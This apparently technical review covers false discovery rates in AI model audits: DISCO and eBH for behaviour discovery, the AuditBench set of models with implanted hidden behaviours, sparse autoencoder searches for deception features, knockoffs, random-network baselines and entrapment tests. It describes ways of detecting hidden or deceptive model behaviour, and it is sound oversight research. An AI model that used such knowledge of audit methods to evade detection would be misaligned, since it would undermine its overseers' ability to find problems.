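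- Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over a fixed set of categories.
- Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories and samples several answers to each query.
- Adaptive red teaming writes small batches of unusual queries, using the answers to each batch to write the next.
- The investigator agent keeps a log of every query and answer and uses it to choose new queries and hypotheses. It comes from *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of 56 language models in which researchers had implanted hidden behaviours.

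None of the five tasks concerned harm. The text tasks asked when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and when it answers contested questions without hedging words. The image tasks asked which colours of cat a model favours, when it draws people as right-handed, and which patterns it can complete symmetrically. The estimated FDRs, averaged over tasks, were:

| Method | Text, unaided | Text, with eBH | Images, unaided | Images, with eBH |
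|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1% | 67% | 19% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 2% | 67% | 7% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 2% | 53% | 10% |

The paper reports FDRs of roughly 40% to 95% for unaided methods. The unweighted average over the seven combinations of task and models ranges from 38% for the investigator agent to 82% for self-report. The choice of model can matter as much as the method. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the auditor and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Self-report did poorly partly because it involves no testing. For example, one of its claims was that the image model gpt-image-2 completed dense or fragmented patterns correctly well under 90% of the time, but the model succeeded on 99 of 100 new attempts.

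To add eBH, Madras and colleagues spent half of the query budget on the unaided method and the other half on fresh tests of the hypotheses it returned. The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. Some of that loss may come from the smaller search budget rather than the stricter standard of evidence.

On the handedness task, eBH did not keep the estimated FDR near its 10% limit. The estimates for four of the five methods were between 17% and 29%, and three of the 95% intervals were entirely above 10%. Madras and colleagues suspect that these methods' prompts let through hypotheses that a later test can't properly verify.

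### How DISCO lets the number of hypotheses vary

DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested instead of a maximum set in advance. It repeats these steps until the query budget runs out:

1. A selector model chooses a hypothesis it has already tested or writes a new one. Before a new hypothesis gets any queries, an agent fixes its statistical test and null rate.
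2. A separate model call, which sees the hypothesis but none of the earlier answers, writes a batch of 20 to 50 queries.
3. The target model answers them, and the agent scores the answers and calculates a p-value.
4. DISCO converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running product by it.
5. DISCO freezes the hypothesis, so that it gets no more queries, if the product reaches 50 or the hypothesis has had three batches. It also abandons any hypothesis whose product falls below 0.99.

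At the end, DISCO applies eBH to all the hypotheses it tested, including those it abandoned.

In the main version, the selector sees only whether each product is below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50, so the target's answers can influence the number of hypotheses only through these three bins. Given the history of a hypothesis's bins, its exact e-value provides no further information about how many hypotheses the agent went on to test. The proof can therefore treat the number of hypotheses as fixed, but it must use the average e-value within a bin, which can exceed 1.

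In the simplest case, with one bin below the ceiling and one above, the guarantee is

FDR ≤ α × E + K × P.

E is the average final e-value of a true null that stays below the ceiling, P is the chance that a true null ever reaches it, and K is the largest possible number of hypotheses. With α at 5%, K at 30, κ at 0.5, a ceiling of 200 and at most three batches per hypothesis, P is 0.00006 and the bound is 5.2%. Giving the selector more information can raise the bound substantially. With κ at 0.2, the bound is 7.0% with two bins and up to ten batches, but 28% with three bins and up to three batches.

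For their experiments, Madras and colleagues used a different guarantee, calculated after each run. It assumes that every hypothesis that reached the ceiling is real, so only the others count towards the expected errors. If most hypotheses reached the ceiling, the threshold for the rest is lower. The probability that this assumption fails is at most about 3% on average, and 6.1% in the worst run. Even if every flag were wrong whenever the assumption failed, the overall FDR would be at most about 13% for a nominal limit of 10%.

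The proof also requires that the target's answer to a query not depend on earlier queries. This holds for a fixed model that starts each conversation with no memory of previous ones, but not for a model that keeps information about its users between conversations.

### What DISCO found

Madras and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew which patterns were real. DISCO and eBH with a maximum set in advance kept the FDR below all four limits they tried, from 1% to 20%. With a simpler rule, which flags any hypothesis as soon as its e-value reaches 1/α, the FDR exceeded these limits.

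On the tasks with real models, the average results per run at a 10% limit were:

| Method | Text: true discoveries | Text: FDR | Images: true discoveries | Images: FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Same search, eBH with a maximum set in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| Same search, flag at an e-value of 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |

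DISCO made about 65% more true discoveries than the search with a preset maximum. It did not do better on the symmetry task, where it averaged 1.05 true discoveries and the investigator agent with eBH averaged 1.25. The figures for DISCO combine the main version, whose selector could not see the answers, with one whose selector saw exact e-values and summaries of the answers. Hiding the answers seems to have done no harm, since the main version made more true discoveries, 8.9 against 5.3 on text and 7.0 against 6.8 on images.

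The simple rule did about as well as DISCO, although it has no FDR guarantee. It limits only the false positive rate, to 10%, so most of its flags can be false when nearly all the hypotheses are true nulls. If 19 of 20 hypotheses were true nulls, for example, the rule could raise an average of 1.9 false flags alongside one correct flag.

Real patterns were probably common in these tasks. On the handedness task, DISCO made an average of 13.3 discoveries from at most 20 batches of queries, so most discoveries needed only one or two batches. An audit for rare harms would probably test many more true nulls for each real pattern, as the simulations did, and the simple rule failed in those simulations.

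### Replication as a measure of truth

Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, so Madras and colleagues checked discoveries by replication. For each discovery, a new agent wrote 100 fresh queries, scored the target's answers and ran a statistical test. They counted a discovery as true if the p-value was at most 0.05.

This standard rejects many small but real effects. On the hedging task, the null rate for answers without hedging words was 33%. If the true rate for some topic were 40%, only about 38% of replications with 100 queries would confirm the difference. When there is no real effect, a hypothesis still passes up to 5% of the time.

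The main FDR estimates come from Storey's estimator, applied to the replication p-values with a cutoff of 0.5. It counts the p-values above 0.5, doubles the count and divides by the number of discoveries. Madras and colleagues describe it as unbiased when the p-values of true nulls are uniform. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, calls it "conservatively biased", because some real effects also have p-values above the cutoff. With uniform null p-values, its average is

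π₀ + (1 − π₀) × (chance that a real effect's p-value exceeds λ) / (1 − λ),

where π₀ is the true share of nulls and λ is the cutoff. Storey's own simulation used the same cutoff of 0.5. When 10% of the hypotheses were true nulls, the estimate averaged 14.1%, as the formula predicts for real effects that have a 2.3% chance of exceeding the cutoff. *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion* (2022) gives two exceptions in which there is no bias: when every hypothesis is a true null with a uniform p-value, and when no real effect can have a p-value above the cutoff. The claim in the DISCO paper is therefore wrong in general, but this error makes the estimated FDRs too high, not too low.

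The null p-values weren't all uniform, either. *Multiple testing with discrete data* (2014) separates the estimator's bias into a part from real effects and a part from true nulls. The second part is zero only if the null p-values are uniform. When an auditor claims that a model fails often but the model succeeds on 99 of 100 attempts, the p-value is close to 1, and the estimator counts that one false claim as two. This probably exaggerates the error rates of the worst unaided methods. For self-report on text, the estimator gives 93%, while 84% of the discoveries failed to replicate.

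Capping the estimate at 100% has the opposite effect. If a list contains only one flag and that flag is false, the uncapped estimate is 0% or 200% with about equal probability, so it averages 100%, which is correct. The cap reduces the 200% to 100%, which lowers the average to 50%. If Madras and colleagues capped each run's estimate separately, they understated the FDR of methods that returned very short lists, as several did after eBH.

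The broad result doesn't depend on the estimator. When the FDR was estimated simply as the share of findings that failed to replicate, the five unaided methods had average FDRs of 43% to 72% over the seven combinations of task and models, while DISCO had 3% on text and 2% on images.

Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, use e-values to bound the share of an agent's decisions that were correct, and test the method on agents that try to speed up a Python library. An auditor could use the same formulas with "true null" in place of "correct decision". In the simplest version, each hypothesis contributes 2 − e, or zero if e is above 2, and the average is an upper estimate of the share of true nulls. E-values of 0.5, 1 and 8 contribute 1.5, 1 and 0, for an estimate of 83%. Storey's estimator, applied to the same e-values after converting them to p-values, would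 give 133%. Cho and colleagues prove that their estimate is never higher than Storey's in this setting. Their general version also allows the number of hypotheses and the stopping time to depend on the data, but its bound holds only on average across runs.

Replication can also confirm patterns that are artefacts of the audit. The search and the replication used the same models to write queries and score answers. One confirmed discovery was that prompts for gentle or patient cats produce more orange cats than prompts for angry ones. If the query writer tends to put gentle cats in sunny kitchens and angry cats in dark alleys, the setting could explain the difference, and new queries from the same writer would reproduce it. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in other ways, and leave this to future work. An auditor could test whether it does by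 having people or a different model write the replication queries.

### Fresh queries instead of decoys

An audit with e-values needs no decoys or harmless reference examples, because each null hypothesis specifies how a true null behaves. The auditor therefore does not have to show that generated text resembles real harmless outputs, but does need fresh queries and a sensible null rate for every hypothesis.

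A discovery shows only that a behavior's rate exceeds the null rate. If a model gives dangerous medical advice 0.2% of the time, an agent that tests against a null rate of 0.1% may correctly report a discovery, while an agent that tests against 1% correctly reports none. In the recipe and hedging tasks, the researchers specified the null rate in the agent's instructions. An agent that sets its own null rates could make many true but trivial discoveries by setting them low.

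Detecting rare harms also takes many queries. Suppose the null is that at most 1% of answers on some topic are harmful, and the true rate is 3%. Even if the auditor bets on exactly 3%, the e-value typically takes about 300 queries to reach 50. For a null of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.3%, it takes about 3,000. DISCO's experiments allowed 60 to 150 queries per hypothesis, which was enough because the behaviours were common. An auditor working only from stored conversations can't send new queries, but can set some conversations aside before the agent starts looking for patterns.

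### What a biased judge does to the evidence

The p-values and e-values describe the rate at which the judge flags answers, not the rate at which answers are harmful. Suppose the null is true and exactly 1% of answers are harmful. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate will flag about 2.9% of answers. An auditor who bets on 3% will typically reach an e-value of 50 after about 330 queries, almost as fast as if the null were false. More queries make this worse because the bet now favours the auditor, so the e-value tends to compound.

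The eBH guarantee then fails. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that the proof only requires the expected e-values of the true nulls to sum to at most the number of hypotheses. A few tests can therefore be slightly biased if the others are conservative. But if every hypothesis is a true null and its e-value averages 3 instead of 1, the bound on the FDR rises from 10% to 30%. An e-value that is a product over hundreds of biased queries can average far more than 3.

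Replication doesn't help if the same judge scores the new answers. Most of DISCO's tasks avoided this problem because a program could count words or hedges, or compare pixels. The cat and handedness tasks, which relied on a model to classify images, produced most of the high FDR estimates after eBH. Inconsistent classifications could be part of the reason, although the paper doesn't test this. Judging harm is harder than identifying an orange cat. Cho and colleagues warn that labels from a language model can cause substantial bias even when the model is fairly accurate.

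An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can test against the rate of flags expected under the null, which in the example is 2.9% of answers rather than 1%. The test is then valid again but much weaker. If the true rate of harm is 3%, the judge flags about 4.6% of answers, and reaching an e-value of 50 typically takes about 830 queries instead of 300. The error rates must also be measured on the topic being tested, because a judge that errs more on one topic can create a false pattern, as in the earlier example of medical answers.

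## False discoveries among a model's internal features

An auditor with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs of harm there as well as in the model's answers. For example, a feature that represents deception might reveal that the model is misleading a user even when its answer looks innocent. But a search through tens of thousands of features can turn up many that only resemble what the auditor is looking for.

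Most of these audits use a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder calculates the features from a vector of activations x, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ),

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector, z₁ to zₘ are the feature activations, which can't be negative, and λ sets the penalty for activity. The penalty keeps most activations at zero. Each feature has its own direction, a fixed vector that the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's activation. An auditor can therefore remove a feature by subtracting its contribution, which researchers call ablation.

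To find deception features, an auditor could run deceptive and honest texts through the model and rank the features by how much their average activation differs between the two groups. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

### Three claims about a feature

A flag on a feature can mean any of three things:

- Association: the feature's activation is related to the label.
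- Conditional association: the feature adds information about the label that the other features don't provide.
- Use: changing the feature changes what the model does.

One list of flagged features can have three different false discovery rates, depending on whether the claim is that the features are associated with deception, that they are associated with it given the other features, or that the model uses them. Each claim has its own true nulls. Suppose two features are active on exactly the same deceptive texts. Both are associated with deception, but neither adds information once the other is known, so both are true nulls for conditional association. The model might use one, both or neither. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly separates features that predict sentiment, features that can steer it and features that mediate the model's own decisions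 about it, and notes each claim needs a different test.

If a feature's label describes the text a model reads, a correct flag for deception shows only that the feature responds to deceptive text. The feature may be inactive when the model itself deceives someone.

An auditor can test association by shuffling the labels. Conditional association is harder to test, because the comparison has to preserve the relationships among the features.

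### How knockoffs work

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without looking at the labels. Let X be the activations of p features, X̃ their knockoffs and Y the label. The knockoffs must meet two conditions:

- Swap condition: exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged.
- No extra information: given X, the knockoffs are independent of Y.

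A shuffled copy of a feature fails the swap condition. If one feature responds to "terrible" and another to "awful", the two will often be active in the same reviews, but a shuffled copy of the first would lose this correlation with the second. A knockoff must preserve it. If a feature adds no predictive information beyond the other features, nothing in the data then distinguishes it from its knockoff, so either is equally likely to look more useful. The decoy method's equal-chance assumption therefore holds by construction.

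If the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, a formula produces exact knockoffs:

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + UL, with LᵀL = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S,

where I is the identity matrix, U is fresh random noise and S is a diagonal matrix. The knockoffs have the same covariances with one another as the real features do. They also have the same covariances with the real features, except that each feature's covariance with its own knockoff is lower by the matching entry of S. For a single feature with variance 1, the formula reduces to (1 − s)X + √(2s − s²) × noise.

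A larger s makes the knockoff easier to tell from the original, which increases power. But if every diagonal entry of S has the same value s, then s can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, that limit is 0.1, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original. One pair of near-duplicate features can therefore reduce the power to detect all the others.

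### The Pythia-70M study

Enkhbayar applied Gaussian knockoffs to 4,096 film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. He kept the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation and fitted a logistic regression to all 512 features and their knockoffs together, with a penalty that favours small coefficients. The statistic for feature j is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient and β̃ⱼ its knockoff's. A positive W is a win for the feature, and a negative W is a win for the knockoff. With the added-1 rule from target-decoy competition and a limit of 10%, the study selected the 129 features with W of at least 0.158.

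This result is possible only if at most 11 features have W of −0.158 or below. With 11 such features, the estimated false discovery rate is (11 + 1)/129, or 9.3%, and a twelfth would raise it to 10.1%. If true nulls beat their knockoffs twice as often as they lost to them, 11 knockoff wins would imply 22 false selections, or 17% of the 129 selected features.

The equal-chance assumption could fail in this way because the features are far from Gaussian. The feature with the third-highest W, for example, was nonzero on only 5.2% of the sentences. Gaussian knockoffs match the features' averages and covariances, but their values are almost never exactly zero and are often negative.

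This mismatch can favour true nulls. Suppose feature A is active exactly when feature B is, though by unrelated amounts, and the label depends only on whether B is active. A then adds no information about the label once B is known. But the regression treats B's effect as proportional to its activation, so A improves the prediction by indicating whether B is active at all. A's knockoff matches A's correlations but indicates this less reliably, so A will probably beat its knockoff more than half the time. A better knockoff would be zero as often as its original and active alongside the same other features.

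Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian approximation in his abstract, but in his introduction he claims a guarantee that does not require normality. He also has to estimate the covariance matrix, which has about 131,000 distinct entries, from 4,096 sentences.

Choosing features by activity doesn't break the guarantee, because the filter ignores the labels. But the guarantee then covers only the most active 1.6% of features, which is a serious limitation for rare harms. Among the study's ten highest-ranked features, the lowest average activation was 0.098. To match that, a feature active on 1 in 1,000 texts would need to average 98 on those texts, whereas the ten features averaged between 0.3 and 3.1 when active. Filtering by activity can also favour uninformative features. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), ranking features by how often they were active selected features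 that were always active and had "the" as their top word.

Keeping the whole dictionary doesn't make rare features testable either. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) corrects for every feature in the dictionary, but most of them were never active on its test videos. An audit can't test a feature without texts that activate it.

### What the Pythia results do and don't support

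Nobody knows which of the 512 features are true nulls, so there is no way to check the study's error rate. The reported classifier accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the same sentences used to train the classifier. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the classifier used only the selected features or all the features and knockoffs.

Enkhbayar also cites the gap in W between the selected features and the rest as evidence, but a gap is inevitable because he selected the features for their high W. He reports that their average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and that Cohen's d between the groups is 1.79. If W were pure noise with a normal distribution, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2 and a Cohen's d of about 2.7.

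Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. But limiting false selections does little to show that the rejected features are noise. They may add too little information to detect, or they may repeat information from other features, since knockoffs test conditional association. The study's own figures suggest that it missed some features that add information. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive. If true nulls are no more likely to be positive than negative, the other 180 imply at most about 360 true nulls, and so at least about 150 features that add information. The selected list should contain about 117 such features. Chance could easily move the estimate of 150 by 20 or more in either direction.

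He also describes the features with the most negative W, down to −0.445, as misleading. But the method assumes that a true null gets a large negative W by chance as often as a large positive one. The study used only one random seed, and another seed would produce different knockoffs and might change which features come out negative.

### An audit of GPT-2's mistakes

Even a very strict correction for multiple testing can leave an auditor with the wrong explanation. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features associated with ordinary mistakes by GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". It got 61 of 300 prompts wrong.

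Researchers tested all 24,576 features of a sparse autoencoder and applied the Holm correction. For m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff. With valid p-values and α at 0.05, the chance of even one false association is at most 5%. The first cutoff was about 0.000002, and 146 features passed.

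The highest-ranked feature had a Cohen's d of 2.93, and an automated labeller had described it as relating to cryptographic keys. In the prompts, it responded to "the keys", one of eight objects that John might hand over. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys and on 19 of the other 255. Without the keys prompts, only five features passed the correction. Some of that drop is due to lower statistical power, since only 19 failures remained, but most of the 146 features had probably been responding to the word "keys".

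Moghadasi and Ghaderi then removed the top feature's contribution on the keys prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 3 correct answers out of 45 to 2. When they generated new prompts with four other random seeds, the model still failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts, but a different feature ranked first each time. The top ten features in the original run had nearly equal values of d, from 2.66 to 2.93, which makes the change in ranking less surprising.

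The features also predicted failure no better than the raw activations. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.927 with the top 100 features and 0.929 with the 768 raw activations. The 0.927 is somewhat too high if the top 100 were selected using all the prompts, including those held out to test the prediction.

### Features that respond to words instead of concepts

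An auditor can test for this kind of error by adding the words suspected of activating a feature to other texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for features that seem to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between reasoning and other text. They inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

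For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, both texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the features met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. They are not all false discoveries in every sense, because they were associated with reasoning text and the criteria are deliberately strict, requiring a genuine feature to keep responding to reasoning when the vocabulary and style change. The share of features that respond to inserted words may also be somewhat overestimated, because Ma and colleagues tried several methods of insertion and classified each feature by its strongest response.

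They suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours words over concepts. Suppose reasoning always comes with one cue of strength 1, and with varied content of the same total strength spread over 100 directions, each with a typical strength of 0.1. A penalty that subtracts 0.3 from every activation, and sets anything smaller to zero, leaves the cue at 0.7 but preserves less than 0.3% of the varied content's energy (the sum of its squared activations). This simplified model does not describe how an autoencoder trains. Deception can also take many forms, so an audit for it could similarly flag features for words like "secretly".

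### From association to use

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why natural text can't generally show whether a model uses a feature. In its simplest example, two internal variables always have the same value in natural text, and the output equals the second. A regression of the output on the first variable predicts that raising that variable by 1 will raise the output by 1, but editing it alone doesn't change the output. More text would not reveal the error, because the two variables never differ in it.

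One study tested features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming a country's capital. It selected features with a test of association and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, then compared the effect a regression predicted for each feature with the effect of a very small edit, calculated from the model's gradients. The median ratio of the calculated effect to the predicted one was between 2.8% and 4.6%, depending on the model, so limiting false associations did not make the regression a good guide to what an edit would do.

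When Guo and colleagues ablated single features and the output changed, the gradients had predicted the correct direction in 91–97% of cases and the regression in 17–35%. The regression's figures are low partly because it used only the last position in the prompt, where many features were never active, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The gradients are reliable only for modest edits, and their predictions failed for most features at five times the highest activation observed.

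The ranking of features changed too. In an example chosen after the results were known, Gemma 2 9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first for association barely affected the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tests the features of a physics model in a sequence that an auditor could copy. It ranks features by association on one set of data, checks them against matched controls on another, and calls a feature causal only if removing or adding it has the expected effect on the model's predictions.

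### Testing against randomised networks

An auditor may also want to know whether the model learned a feature in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking this by running the same analysis on networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because they did not correct for the number of regions tested.

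The paper's example uses 300 film reviews and a randomly initialised copy of BERT, a small language model. Several components of the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, although the network had not been trained. Correcting for multiple testing would probably remove these correlations. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss.

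The proposed test compares a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy, for the trained network with the same statistic for B randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

This is a conformal p-value with random networks as the references.

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of the network. This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with negative reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained network's middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already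 in the input.

A sentiment feature in a random network is therefore not a false discovery if the auditor claims only an association. It is false if the claim is that the model learned to recognise sentiment. Which claim the test addresses depends on what the auditor randomises:

| Randomised | What remains | What a higher score for the original suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The trained network and its features | The features are associated with the label |
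| All weights | The architecture and a consistent vector for each word | Training contributed something |
| All weights except the word vectors at the input | What the trained word vectors contain | The later layers contributed something |
| One block of layers | What the other layers compute | That block contributed something |
| Orientation of the activation vectors | Everything a linear probe can read | The particular directions matter |
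| The vector for a word, each time it occurs | The trained weights, with no link to the words | The score depends on which words appear |

Rejecting any of these nulls is weaker evidence than it may seem. For example, when all the weights are random, the null hypothesis is that the trained network is no different from a random one. The auditor already knows this is false, so a small p-value shows that training raised the score, but not that the model uses the feature.

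### Interpretable features in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models. A language model explained each feature from the texts that activated it most, then tried to predict from that explanation which words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, the predictions scored similarly for the trained and random networks. Scores fell to nearly chance when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

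A high interpretability score therefore isn't enough to show that a model learned a feature. But the random networks tended to have simpler features, which responded to one or a few words at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues measured this range as the entropy of each feature's activity across words. An auditor could use the same measure to pick out features that are probably just word detectors.

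Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random networks for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest, and they cite earlier studies that found clear differences in one-layer transformers and chess models. They also acknowledge that a random network performs a basic computation by preserving the structure of its input, so the autoencoder may be describing that computation correctly.

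An auditor can't calculate a separate p-value for each feature this way, because a given feature of one autoencoder has no counterpart in an autoencoder trained on another network. The auditor can compare counts instead. If 200 features of the trained network pass a threshold for association with deception, and random networks average 60, about 30% of the list could have arisen without training. This is a rough estimate, since training may replace some simple features with more complex ones.

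Two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the autoencoders shared 30% of their features. A feature that appears with only one seed isn't necessarily false, because two autoencoders may divide the same information differently, but a flag on it is harder to reproduce.

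### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems, each of which can produce false flags on features:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as the random seed or the number of features tested.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. If a model represents deception only through many features together, any single feature will be a poor description.
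- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the auditor measures one thing and reports another, such as measuring association and reporting use.

Corrections for multiple testing reduce only estimation error, and randomised networks help with much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability needs different experiments, as a small example in the paper shows. Two internal variables, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either variable is 1. Setting just one of them to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. An auditor who ablates one feature at a time would therefore conclude that the model uses neither. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the model uses A. Similarly, the failed ablation in GPT-2 doesn't prove that the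 keys feature had no role, since other features may have had the same effect.

In a large model, the auditor may not know which combinations to test. The paper argues that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its answer to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework.

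### Features wrongly credited to fine-tuning

Auditors may also ask which features appeared during fine-tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chatbot and can introduce problems such as flattery or deception. To find these features, they can use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and the chatbot at once. Each feature has one activation and a separate direction for each model. If the length of the base model's direction shrinks to almost zero, researchers call the feature "chat-only" and may conclude that fine-tuning created it.

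Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the training penalty can produce this result even when both models have the concept. The original type of crosscoder pays a penalty of

activation × (length of base direction + length of chat direction).

If a concept is weaker in the base model, removing its base direction can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the error. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with two features, one for each model. The total penalty is the same as for one shared feature, so the penalty does not steer training toward the correct description. Some pairs of chat-only and base-only features had identical directions.

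To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a feature's chat direction and find the multiplier β that best fits it to each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's should be close to 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and close to 1 if it is equally present in both. They calculate separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A high ratio in the reconstructed part means other features already describe the concept in the base model. A high ratio in the missed part means the penalty removed a direction the base model uses.

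When this test was applied to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed at least one of the two checks. Shuffling labels would not have revealed these errors, because a feature could describe the chat model well even when the claim about where it came from was wrong.

A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, with no direct penalty on the length of directions, largely avoided both problems. Its chat-only features included several related to refusals, with different triggers, and one for false information. Some of these affected the model's behaviour when the researchers tested them, which is stronger evidence than a label and the lack of a corresponding direction in the base model.

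## Testing an error estimate with planted candidates

An audit's reported false discovery rate, say 5%, depends on assumptions that are hard to check one by one, such as the assumption that a harmless output and its decoy are equally likely to get the higher score. An auditor can test the reported rate as a whole by hiding candidates known to be harmless among the real ones, running the audit as usual and counting how many of the hidden candidates it flags. Proteomics researchers call this entrapment.

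The audit's software can identify the decoys and uses them to set its threshold, but only the person running the test can identify the entrapment candidates. The software treats these as real candidates, so in an audit by competition each one gets its own decoy and can end up on the list of flags.

### Estimating the errors from planted flags

Suppose an auditor mixes 10,000 planted harmless outputs with 10,000 real ones, and the audit flags 950 real outputs and 50 planted ones. The 50 are certainly false, but some of the 950 may be false too. Wen and colleagues analyse three estimators found in published tests. Here N_T is the number of real flags, N_E the number of planted flags, and r the number of planted candidates per real one:

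| Estimator | Formula | In the example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | N_E / (N_T + N_E) | 5% | That the audit exceeds its limit |
| Combined | N_E(1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E) | 10% | That the audit keeps to its limit |
| Sample | (N_E/r) / N_T | 5.3% | Neither |

The lower bound counts only flags on planted outputs as false, which assumes that every flag on a real output is correct. The combined estimate also allows for false flags among the real outputs. If the audit flags harmless real outputs as often as planted ones, 10,000 harmless real outputs would produce about 50 false flags. Some of the real outputs may be harmful, which leaves fewer to flag wrongly, so the combined estimate is an upper bound on average.

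The sample estimate excludes the planted flags. If 50 of the 950 real flags are false, an estimate of 5.3% is correct for those 950. But the audit applied its limit to all 1,000 flags, of which 100 (10%) are false. An auditor who compared 5.3% with a limit of 5% would think the audit had nearly met the limit, when its error rate was twice the limit. Wen and colleagues show that the sample estimate is usually too low but can be too high.

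Comparing the two bounds with the audit's limit leads to one of three verdicts:

- Controlled: the upper bound is at or below the limit.
- Failed: the lower bound is above the limit.
- Inconclusive: the limit lies between the bounds.

In the example, an audit with a limit of 12% would pass and one with a limit of 3% would fail. At 5% the result is inconclusive, because the lower bound equals the limit but doesn't exceed it. Wen and colleagues place the burden of proof on the developer, so they treat an inconclusive result as tentative evidence against the tool. They also expect a valid method to pass on any reasonably large dataset.

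Chance also affects the test's result. With 50 planted flags, the 95% interval for the expected number is about 37 to 66, so the lower bound could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.6%. Repeating the test with new planted candidates and averaging the results brings the estimate closer to the false discovery rate, which is itself an average.

### The paired estimator

Wen and colleagues propose a tighter upper bound that requires a planted partner for each real candidate, such as a harmless output on the same topic. If the real output is harmless too, either member of the pair is equally likely to score higher. For each harmless pair in which the audit flags only the planted member, there should therefore be about one in which it flags only the real member. When the audit flags both members of a harmless pair, the planted one should score higher half the time, so doubling the number of such cases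 estimates how many real members it has wrongly flagged along with their partners. The estimate is

(N_E + A + 2B) / (N_T + N_E),

where A is the number of pairs in which the audit flags only the planted member, and B the number in which it flags both and the planted member scores higher.

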